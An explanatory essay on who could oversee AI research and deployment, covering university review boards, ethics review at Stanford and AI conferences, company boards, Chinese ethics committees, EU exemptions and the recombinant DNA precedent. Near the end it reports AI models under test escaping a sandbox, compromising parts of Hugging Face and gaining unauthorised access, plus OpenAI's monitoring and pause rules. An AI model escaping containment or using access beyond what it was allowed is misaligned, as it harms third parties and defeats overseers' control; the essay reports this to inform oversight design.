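# Who could oversee AI research and deployment beyond university review boards

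## What do university review boards do, and why does most AI work fall outside them?

A review board is a committee that approves or refuses research on human participants. In the United States it is formally called an institutional review board, or IRB; elsewhere it is often called an ethics committee. It is meant to protect the people being studied, such as patients in a drug trial, students in a psychology experiment, or people whose medical records a researcher wants to read.

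Most AI development looks nothing like this. Companies do it, and the work consists largely of training, which adjusts a model using vast amounts of text, images or code, and deployment, which puts the resulting system to use. Deployment can be internal, when a company uses a model in its own work, sometimes before anyone outside has seen it. The most consequential companies are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. If a criminal uses one of their models to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer even though they never took part in any research. Review boards are still the natural place to begin, because they hold a power that few other overseers have, and because the limits of that power show what other bodies would have to supply.

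### How a board works

The American system of review boards grew out of a scandal over a syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute enrolled hundreds of African American men to study the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until an Associated Press article described their mistreatment in 1972. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, describes this history.

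Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required any organisation seeking money from the federal health department for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up a review board. The Act also created a commission to identify ethical principles for this research. Its Belmont Report of 1979 set out respect for persons (letting people decide for themselves and giving extra protection to those less able to do so), beneficence (avoiding harm and maximising benefits) and justice (sharing the burdens and benefits fairly). In 1991, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and other agencies adopted a joint regulation reflecting these principles, the Common Rule, which HHS codifies at 45 CFR 46. The agencies revised it substantially in 2017.

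HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the rules for review boards. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but may not join the review. The researcher submits a protocol (the detailed plan of the study) and the consent forms. If the study carries more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination, the board meets to discuss it, and a majority of those present must approve. A single experienced member can review and approve many low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject one.

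Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. It checks that subjects are selected fairly and will give informed consent, unless it has grounds to waive consent. Where the study calls for them, the board also looks for safety monitoring, privacy protection and extra safeguards for vulnerable people.

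On paper, a university review board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it before it begins. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year and may send someone to observe the research. It can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot override a refusal.

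### What the Common Rule covers

Review boards can veto only research that involves human subjects, and both terms have specific definitions. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Intervention includes manipulating a person's surroundings for research purposes. Private information includes medical records and behaviour in settings where people reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording.

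Some work that meets both definitions is still exempt. The 1974 regulations exempted no covered research, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. The current rule has eight exempt categories, which cover ordinary educational practice, many surveys and interviews, brief and harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree beforehand, studies of public benefit programmes, taste tests, and several kinds of reuse of existing data. The data exemptions matter most for AI. A researcher may use identifiable private information without review if it is publicly available, or if the researcher records it in a form that does not readily identify anyone and does not try to contact or re-identify the people concerned.

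The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and an institution that takes such support must promise in writing to comply. Some institutions voluntarily apply the same standards to research with other funding. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate but similar rules for studies of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds the studies. Neither set of rules covers a software company that has no federal research money and no medical product to test.

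Even if Congress extended the rule to every company, Section 46.111(a)(2) would still limit which risks a board weighs against a study's benefits. It says that a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The text gives effects on public policy as an example, which suggests a sensible worry that a board might otherwise block a study because it disliked where the findings could lead. But under this clause, a board counts the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour without counting the harm that someone may later do with that knowledge.

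Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Stanford, says in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* that the law prohibits boards from considering the downstream consequences of research. The prohibition is slightly narrower than that: it covers the effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, and another section of the regulation requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others". A board can therefore consider harm to a bystander during an experiment, but not harm to a stranger two years later from a product built on the results. Levi and her colleagues have proposed a separate ethics review for harms to society.

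### Three cases

In one week of January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. *Informed consent and the ethics of the Facebook news feed study* (Chiong, 2014) reports that users who saw fewer negative posts from friends wrote more positive and fewer negative posts themselves, and users who saw fewer positive posts did the reverse. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), one of them a Facebook employee and the others linked to Cornell University, published the results. Nobody had asked the users for permission, but the three researchers argued that everyone who opened a Facebook account had accepted its data policy, and that this amounted to informed consent.

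The users appear to meet the Common Rule's definition of human subjects, since someone manipulated their surroundings to study them. Yet no board reviewed the experiment before it ran. Experts in Relias Media's *Special Report* explained that the rule did not bind Facebook because it had no federal research funding and no medical product was involved. Cornell was subject to federal rules, but its board decided that Jeffrey Hancock, the Cornell professor on the paper, was not directly engaged in human research. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the university said that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never the data.

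That reasoning is a defensible reading of the text, but it leaves a large gap. Schroeder (2016) notes that the university researchers took part in the initial discussions of the experiment and helped to analyse and write it up. A company can therefore run the part of a study that involves people directly, while academics contribute before and after, without any board having to review it. One argument for restraint comes from Meslin, an expert in the Relias Media report, who thought that virtually every social platform was doing something similar and that singling out Facebook could drive such research underground. The public learned of this experiment only because the researchers published it.

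The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit failed in a different way. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers used AI to write comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without the knowledge of the forum's users or moderators. The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they posed as people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

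This time, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of the Washington Post, the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project the previous year as one of four related studies. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were "not legally binding". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval, although the principal investigator received a warning. After the outcry, the team decided not to publish. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national commission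 on biomedical ethics, restated the usual standard that people who take part in a study must be told about its risks, even low ones.

Whether an American board with a veto would have done better depends on its judgement. The study could not have used the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, because no user had agreed in advance to be misled. The board would therefore have had to decide whether to waive consent. To waive it, the board must find, among other things, that the risk is minimal, that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. The board could have refused, and its refusal would have been binding, but a lenient board could also have talked itself into granting the waiver.

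A training run is harder to bring under the present system. Suppose a frontier developer spends several months training a model on public web pages and licensed books, then runs evaluations (tests of what a model can or tends to do) on a set of programming problems. The company takes no federal research money. It can argue that it is building a product, not seeking generalizable knowledge, though that argument weakens if its staff publish papers on the method. Nobody intervenes in anyone's life or interacts with a participant. The web pages contain plenty of information about real people, but that information is already public.

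If the company also studied identifiable private conversations between users and an earlier model, those users might count as human subjects. A board would then examine consent and privacy for those conversations. Its remit would still not cover whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon, which is likely to be the more serious question for a frontier developer.

AI deployment similarly falls outside board review. Brian Jackson, a pathologist at the University of Utah, gave Relias Media the example of a widely used algorithm for identifying patients with complex health needs, which underestimated the future needs of Black patients. Because hospitals used it to manage cases, it counted as operations rather than research, and no board oversaw it.

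### How well boards protect people

Nobody knows how effective boards are, even for the research they do cover. GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee them, the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) within HHS, check whether boards follow the regulations but have never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. Boards' own measures mostly cover speed, volume and paperwork.

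Inspections of review boards are also rare. About 2,300 boards were active in the United States in 2021. From fiscal year 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, which reached roughly 13 percent of the organisations it oversees. OHRP averaged about seven, or less than 1 percent. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections, while OHRP found that a board had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. Much of this gap probably comes from how the agencies inspect and count. The FDA figure includes only the most serious class of finding, and its inspectors sample up to three protocols, whereas an OHRP team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and sits in on meetings. OHRP's figure is also based on only 29 inspections. Still, inspectors seem to find more problems when they look more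 closely, so an AI company could pass a light inspection and have problems that a closer one would find.

Boards unaffiliated with any research institution, many of them commercial, made up 2 percent of American boards but reviewed 48 percent of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of that share. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pursuing profit or speed could distract such boards from harm to participants. This kind of danger is called capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving those it oversees.

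The evidence for it is only suggestive. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a medical device that did not exist; the board later closed. In the small sample for the 2023 report, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two affiliated boards took about 18 weeks. But the independent boards' speed may reflect paid staff and weekly meetings, and some interviewees praised the training at the commercial firms. University boards also have conflicts of interest. In a 2015 survey of members of academic boards, a quarter of those with conflicts had voted on protocols for which they had a conflict.

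Federal supervision has since weakened. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, OHRP had about 10 staff in 2025, down from about 40 at full strength. Its director lost her job that July, Defino (2025) reported in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted that the government also disbanded the expert committee that advised on human research, whose recent work had included guidance on AI. GAO's updates on its 2023 recommendations record that HHS consulted experts on how to measure effectiveness but adopted no new measure. The FDA now plans to inspect high-volume independent boards at least every five years.

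HHS has listed an update of the Common Rule among its plans to reduce regulatory burdens. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a critical newsletter by Gill (2026), reported in September 2026 that the department was still working on the proposal. Since the stated aim is to simplify, an extension of the rule to AI companies looks unlikely.

### Eight tasks of oversight

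"Oversight" covers several jobs that different bodies could do. For AI, it helps to separate eight of them and ask whether a review board does each one for the research it covers.

| Task | What it means for AI | Does a review board do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Decide what counts as safe enough | Hardly: it applies federal criteria and adds conditions to single studies |
| Gain access | Obtain the models, records and staff needed to judge | Yes, for study documents, and it may observe the research |
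| Test | Find out directly what a system can or tends to do | No: it judges a written plan |
| Decide whether work may proceed | Permit, refuse or attach conditions before a step begins | Yes: this is its main power |
| Monitor | Keep watch after permission, as the system and its uses change | In part, through yearly reviews and researchers' reports |
| Investigate | Establish what happened after a failure, and why | In part; federal agencies can also step in |
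| Punish | Impose a cost on those who broke the rules | Barely: it can withdraw approval but cannot fine anyone |
| Compensate | Pay people who suffered harm | No |

Review boards are therefore best at judging work before it starts. This suits a study with a fixed plan, a known group of subjects and an end date. But an AI model changes with each round of training, and its maker may learn what it can do only by testing it. Reading a protocol is a poor substitute for such tests. It also differs from an audit, in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard.

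Compensation for injury is the weakest protection, even in research that the Common Rule fully covers. For studies above minimal risk, the consent form must explain whether compensation or medical treatment is available if a participant is injured, but the rule does not require anyone to provide either.

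## Can review boards be adapted for companies and for harms to society?

A clause in the American rules stops review boards from considering the long-range effects of research. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that no other country prohibits its research ethics committees from doing so. Removing the clause is the obvious way to widen the boards' remit, but the paper argues against giving them this job. Its reasons are relevant to any attempt to build a similar board for AI.

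### Should boards weigh harms to groups?

Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, argue that boards should weigh harms to groups. They focus on research that relies heavily on data about people, including genetic studies and some machine learning. If a study links an ethnic group to a costly disease, employers or insurers might treat every member of the group worse, including the many who never gave a sample. They want researchers to consider such harms when they design a study, boards to consider them when they review it, and the consent process to disclose them. They also want to reconsider when a board may waive consent.

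In an article by Kusterbeck, Chapman points out that the present rules require researchers to tell participants about benefits to themselves or to others, but only about risks to themselves. So a volunteer may be told that a study could help people like her but not that it could hurt them. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a federal advisory committee that the government has since disbanded, reports that boards already regularly consider risks to people outside a study, despite having no clear mandate to do so.

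Waeiss and colleagues share the worry about groups but think a review board is the wrong place to deal with it. They argue that boards already have too much work and too few resources, and that some members barely know the regulations they apply. Boards are also poorly equipped to foresee distant consequences or to handle the partnerships between universities and companies that are common in AI research. Better consent forms would not solve the problem, because someone who refuses to join a genetic study can still be harmed if other members of her group take part. Researchers may also struggle to say which group is at risk, since analysing the data can create previously unrecognised groups. Above all, Waeiss and colleagues fear that scientists will leave ethics to the board instead of taking responsibility themselves.

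The point about consent is hard to answer. The complaint about overwork and poor training is weaker, since money could fix much of the problem and any replacement would need money too. Waeiss and colleagues rely heavily on the individual researcher's conscience, which is of limited help when an employer decides what to build and when to release it. They are also not neutral, since Levi and two of the others belong to the team behind the Stanford scheme they offer as an alternative.

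*Research and Reasons* (2025), by contrast, defends the existing clause. Chapman and her co-authors, replying to 15 commentaries on their article, said they had mainly wanted to start a discussion, according to the summary of Chapman (2025), in *Wanted, but Elusive*. For AI, the dispute is mostly useful for designing new forms of oversight, because changing what boards consider would still leave most AI companies outside their reach.

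### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gets its leverage from research funding. In the review's first year, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards grants to Stanford researchers, agreed not to release money until an applicant had been through the review (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

Applicants first submit a statement alongside their proposal, describing the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put the principles into practice. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

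HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the panel those it would like to fund. At least two panel members from different fields read each proposal and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel, whose members have come from departments including computer science, medicine, philosophy and history, then meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It lets some proposals through with comments. Other applicants must reply in writing, and sometimes in a meeting, until the panel is satisfied, which can delay their projects. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

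One proposal in the first year was for technology to sense people's stress at work. The applicants acknowledged that oppressive employers might use it for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect their data, which did not address what might happen once the technology left the laboratory. The panel accepted after they promised to explain the importance of the technology's privacy features in every paper from the project. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer who wanted a version without the privacy features.

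The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further work on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. Of these respondents, 58 percent felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

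These answers probably make the scheme look better than it is. Researchers from a third of the projects did not respond, and Bernstein and colleagues note that some researchers had applied to the programme because of its ethics review. Nobody surveyed the researchers before the review, so nobody can tell how much it changed their thinking. The researchers also reported on their own plans, which are weak evidence of whether the finished technology did less harm.

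The scheme has at least lasted, and Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding. Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. In one case, researchers developing an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that it could also help someone design poisons. They consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR, which developed a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

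It is less certain that the approach can work at a larger scale. Waeiss and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of academics' time, and that the review could become a checklist. They also describe a stricter version at the European Research Council, which writes the promised safeguards into the grant agreement for projects with complex ethical issues so that it can enforce them. A company could copy the idea by requiring approval before its teams receive a resource they need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest permission to hire staff, but computing power seems a more natural choice for a frontier developer.

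### Ethics review at conferences

AI conferences control publication, another resource that researchers want. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. It also set up an ethics review for papers that raised concerns. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the organisers' account of the first round. Thirteen papers received ethics reviews. Four were rejected on ethical grounds, and seven were accepted on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset.

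The organisers expanded the process the following year but described it as "educational, not prohibitive". *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds and attached conditions to eight others, all of which it eventually accepted.

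Committees were inconsistent in choosing which papers to flag for ethics review. As part of a wider experiment, two committees separately reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. In about 35 percent of the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers examined, neither reviewer found an ethical issue. Organisers searching by keyword also found papers on face generation and surveillance that nobody had flagged.

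More papers have since been flagged for ethical concerns, but outright rejections remain rare. NeurIPS (2022) confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions and judged four severe enough for rejection or conditional acceptance. NeurIPS (2023) counted 502 flagged papers, 3.8 percent of all submissions. Under the current rules, ethics reviewers only advise (NeurIPS, 2026). The programme committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and it rejects them on ethical grounds only for gross violations of the conference's code.

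Even a rejection may change little, because the authors can take the paper elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied this at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers. It found 446 papers that received an ethics flag, did not appear at the conference and later resurfaced elsewhere. In 217 of them, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 percent, had a relevant change to the methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details or adding a safety evaluation.

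That figure only roughly measures the influence of ethics review. Some of the flags were probably mistaken, as many were at NeurIPS, and it may be right to change nothing in response to a mistaken flag. The study also misses any project that researchers abandoned because of a flag, but some of the 76 may have changed for unrelated reasons. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences offer an ethics review before the main work begins. Such an early review would bring conferences closer to the Stanford model, which reaches researchers while they can still easily change their plans. Neither model covers a company that funds its own research and does not publish it.

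### Boards that companies appoint

A company that wants ethics review has to create the process itself and decide how closely to follow it. After the outcry over its news-feed experiment, Facebook had managers screen research proposals and send difficult ones to a group of employees that included specialists in law and ethics. The group could hold up a study, but its members worked for the company whose research they judged. Its deliberations were private, so outsiders had little way of knowing how often it rejected proposals.

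*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposed a more formal body, modeled mainly on the committees that oversee genetic engineering experiments at research institutions. Riskier projects would receive closer scrutiny.

Some organisations already have internal boards that review algorithms. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them had such a board where they worked. Three of those boards, including the only one at a technology company, had no decision-making power. The two in finance reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones, and no model could go ahead without their agreement. Setting up such boards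 was easier in finance because banks already had specialist staff and procedures for checking the risks of their models.

None of the interviewees thought ordinary review boards were enough for AI. Many liked the idea of a dedicated board, but nobody offered good evidence that such a board prevents harm. One board measured its success by the number of approvals and the problems it caught before deployment. Another measured it by the absence of public failures, though a board that did nothing could also see none for a while.

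Boards of outsiders should find it easier to disagree with management, but they can still have little influence. In March 2019 Google appointed eight people to an external advisory council on AI and other advanced technology. The council could make recommendations but could not block a product. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it could raise any objections.

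Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its ethics board longer and sometimes followed its advice. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project amid the outcry. Public embarrassment apparently stopped the work after the board's vote had failed to prevent the announcement, but board members can carry out a threat to resign only once.

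### Oversight inside frontier developers

Frontier developers have mostly given safety oversight to their executives and boards of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how 12 AI companies describe these arrangements in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent against practices common in industries such as banking, aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 49 percent, OpenAI scored 35 percent, and xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored between 12 and 16 percent.

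| Safeguard | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee responsible for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%, the rest 0% |
| Senior executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Three at 25%, the rest 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |

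OpenAI's arrangement gives directors the clearest power to intervene. The staff Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangers and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can decide without the group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee's influence therefore depends on whether directors learn of a problem in time and are willing to overrule executives.

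The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Unusually, the framework also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust receives the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before deployment, and Anthropic consults it on changes to the framework, but this role doesn't let the trustees veto a release. Their stronger power is choosing directors, since Anthropic designed the trust to select a majority of the company's board over time. Directors can replace a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model.

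All these scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could score badly because it has not described its strong internal checks, or score well for publishing excellent rules that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out. That may help explain why G42, an Emirati company, scored higher on governance than OpenAI.

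Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Google DeepMind's earlier version named three internal councils that helped govern risk, while the version published in September 2025 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". In 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. It published extensive reasons, which makes the decision easier to criticise. Even so, an internal overseer that holds a company to its own policy has less to enforce once the company relaxes that policy.

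### China's compulsory committees

China legally requires some companies to have ethics committees. Its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), in force since December 2023, cover businesses as well as universities and hospitals. An organisation that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and someone from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, require changes or refuse it.

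Some projects then need a second review by a panel of outside experts. In AI, these include work on systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The focus on public opinion suggests the government wants to protect its political control as well as the public.

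The Chinese rules cover private companies and harms to society, which the Common Rule does not. They also address one weakness of the boards at Google and Axon, because a company that must have a committee cannot abolish it when it becomes inconvenient. But the company still appoints the members and makes the initial judgement about whether its work is sensitive. The outside experts can check the committee's decisions only on projects that reach them. There is little public evidence of how often the committees or the experts refuse or substantially change AI projects, so it is hard to tell whether the committees restrain companies or mostly produce paperwork.

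## Who can stop risky AI research before there is a product?

China's ethics committees are unusual because they judge a company's research. Most safety law starts to apply later, when someone sells a product or puts it to use. That is early enough for products like toasters, which rarely hurt the public during development. AI models can do damage sooner, because developers often let them run programs and use other tools during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes two examples. In July 2026 OpenAI said that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection.

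Internal use carries similar risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which failed in new ways when a limited number of staff began using it. The company's earlier evaluations had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new evaluations. This was sensible, but only OpenAI was in a position to respond. A regulator may not know a training run is under way.

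### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act exempts much research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. These exemptions let a doctoral student try out an idea without having to comply with product law, but they also cover months of work at a frontier developer.

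The EU AI Act's research exemptions have limits. A system that serves both scientific and commercial purposes does not meet the "sole purpose" test. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law, such as data protection, still applies to exempt research. The Act also counts a company's own use of an AI system for its intended purpose as putting it into service, so a company cannot indefinitely claim a research exemption for a system it uses in its daily business.

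Internal use of a general-purpose model is harder to classify. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, suggests that a model may stay outside the rules if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps design its successor might fit that description. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's policy for complying with the EU Act and a similar California law, covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

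### How biologists restrained their own research

Governments and scientists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

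In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They had no power to enforce this, but scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

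The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had already created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar approach into guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks, and required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They banned several kinds of experiment, including deliberate release of modified organisms. A 1978 revision gave more decisions to local institutional biosafety committees, which had to include people from outside the institution. It also let the NIH director make exceptions to the bans after consulting the RAC.

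The later guidelines sort experiments by risk. After a revision in 2019, they worked roughly as follows:

| Experiment | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to treat | The NIH director and the local committee, beforehand |
| Cloning genes for extremely lethal toxins | NIH and the local committee, beforehand |
| Most work with dangerous microbes, or with more than ten litres of culture | The local committee, beforehand |
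| Many lower-risk experiments | Nobody beforehand, but the researcher must notify the local committee on starting |
| Exempt experiments | Nobody |

NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. An institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such research, including projects that others funded. NIH could suspend or withdraw the funding of an institution that broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH later took away some of his grants. The penalty presumably deterred others, but it couldn't protect the two patients, whom Cline had already treated.

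Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. NIH invited them to register their committees and submit projects voluntarily, and protected their trade secrets when they did. Many complied, probably more out of self-interest than conscience. Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research, and a scandal could have revived them. A company that ignored accepted precautions would also have struggled to defend itself in court after an accident. Some local governments made compliance mandatory. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and other laboratories for several months while a panel of residents studied them. It then required everyone in the city, including companies, to follow the guidelines, with some additions.

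NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. Its scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus was. Other tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and years of experiments produced no known epidemic. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only local review. The RAC later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy, but it lost its power to approve them in 1997, partly because the FDA was judging the same trials. In 2019 NIH ended the RAC's reviews of individual trials and gave the committee a broader advisory role under a new name.

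### Would the same approach work for AI?

Like AI developers, the biologists faced a danger that nobody could measure, and the people who understood it best were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. Their solution, stricter containment for riskier work, suits AI well. A developer could train a modest model under ordinary security but would need outside permission to give a much stronger one access to the internet. Local committees could handle routine cases and send the most serious ones to a national body.

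Enforcement through funding would work poorly for AI, because universities needed NIH money, whereas frontier developers are funded by investment and sales. Scientists also had little to lose by stopping in 1974, when the biotechnology industry barely existed and a few months' delay meant losing some publications. An AI company that stops may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

AI models are also harder to contain than weakened bacteria because they can find a way out, as OpenAI's models did. The biologists could relax their rules because they repeatedly tested the same few strains, whereas showing that one AI model is safe is weaker evidence about its more capable successor. The organisers of Asilomar also concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. An AI committee with a similar agenda might ensure that a model stays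 in its sandbox without asking whether anyone should build it.

AI research is easier to oversee than gene splicing in one respect. Only a small number of companies can train a frontier model, compared with the thousands of laboratories that could eventually splice genes, so a national body could plausibly know every company involved.

### Who has stopped AI research so far?

AI companies made the clearest recent halts. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rules that followed. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training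 run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a major run stayed on hold and that many research jobs would not restart until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments.

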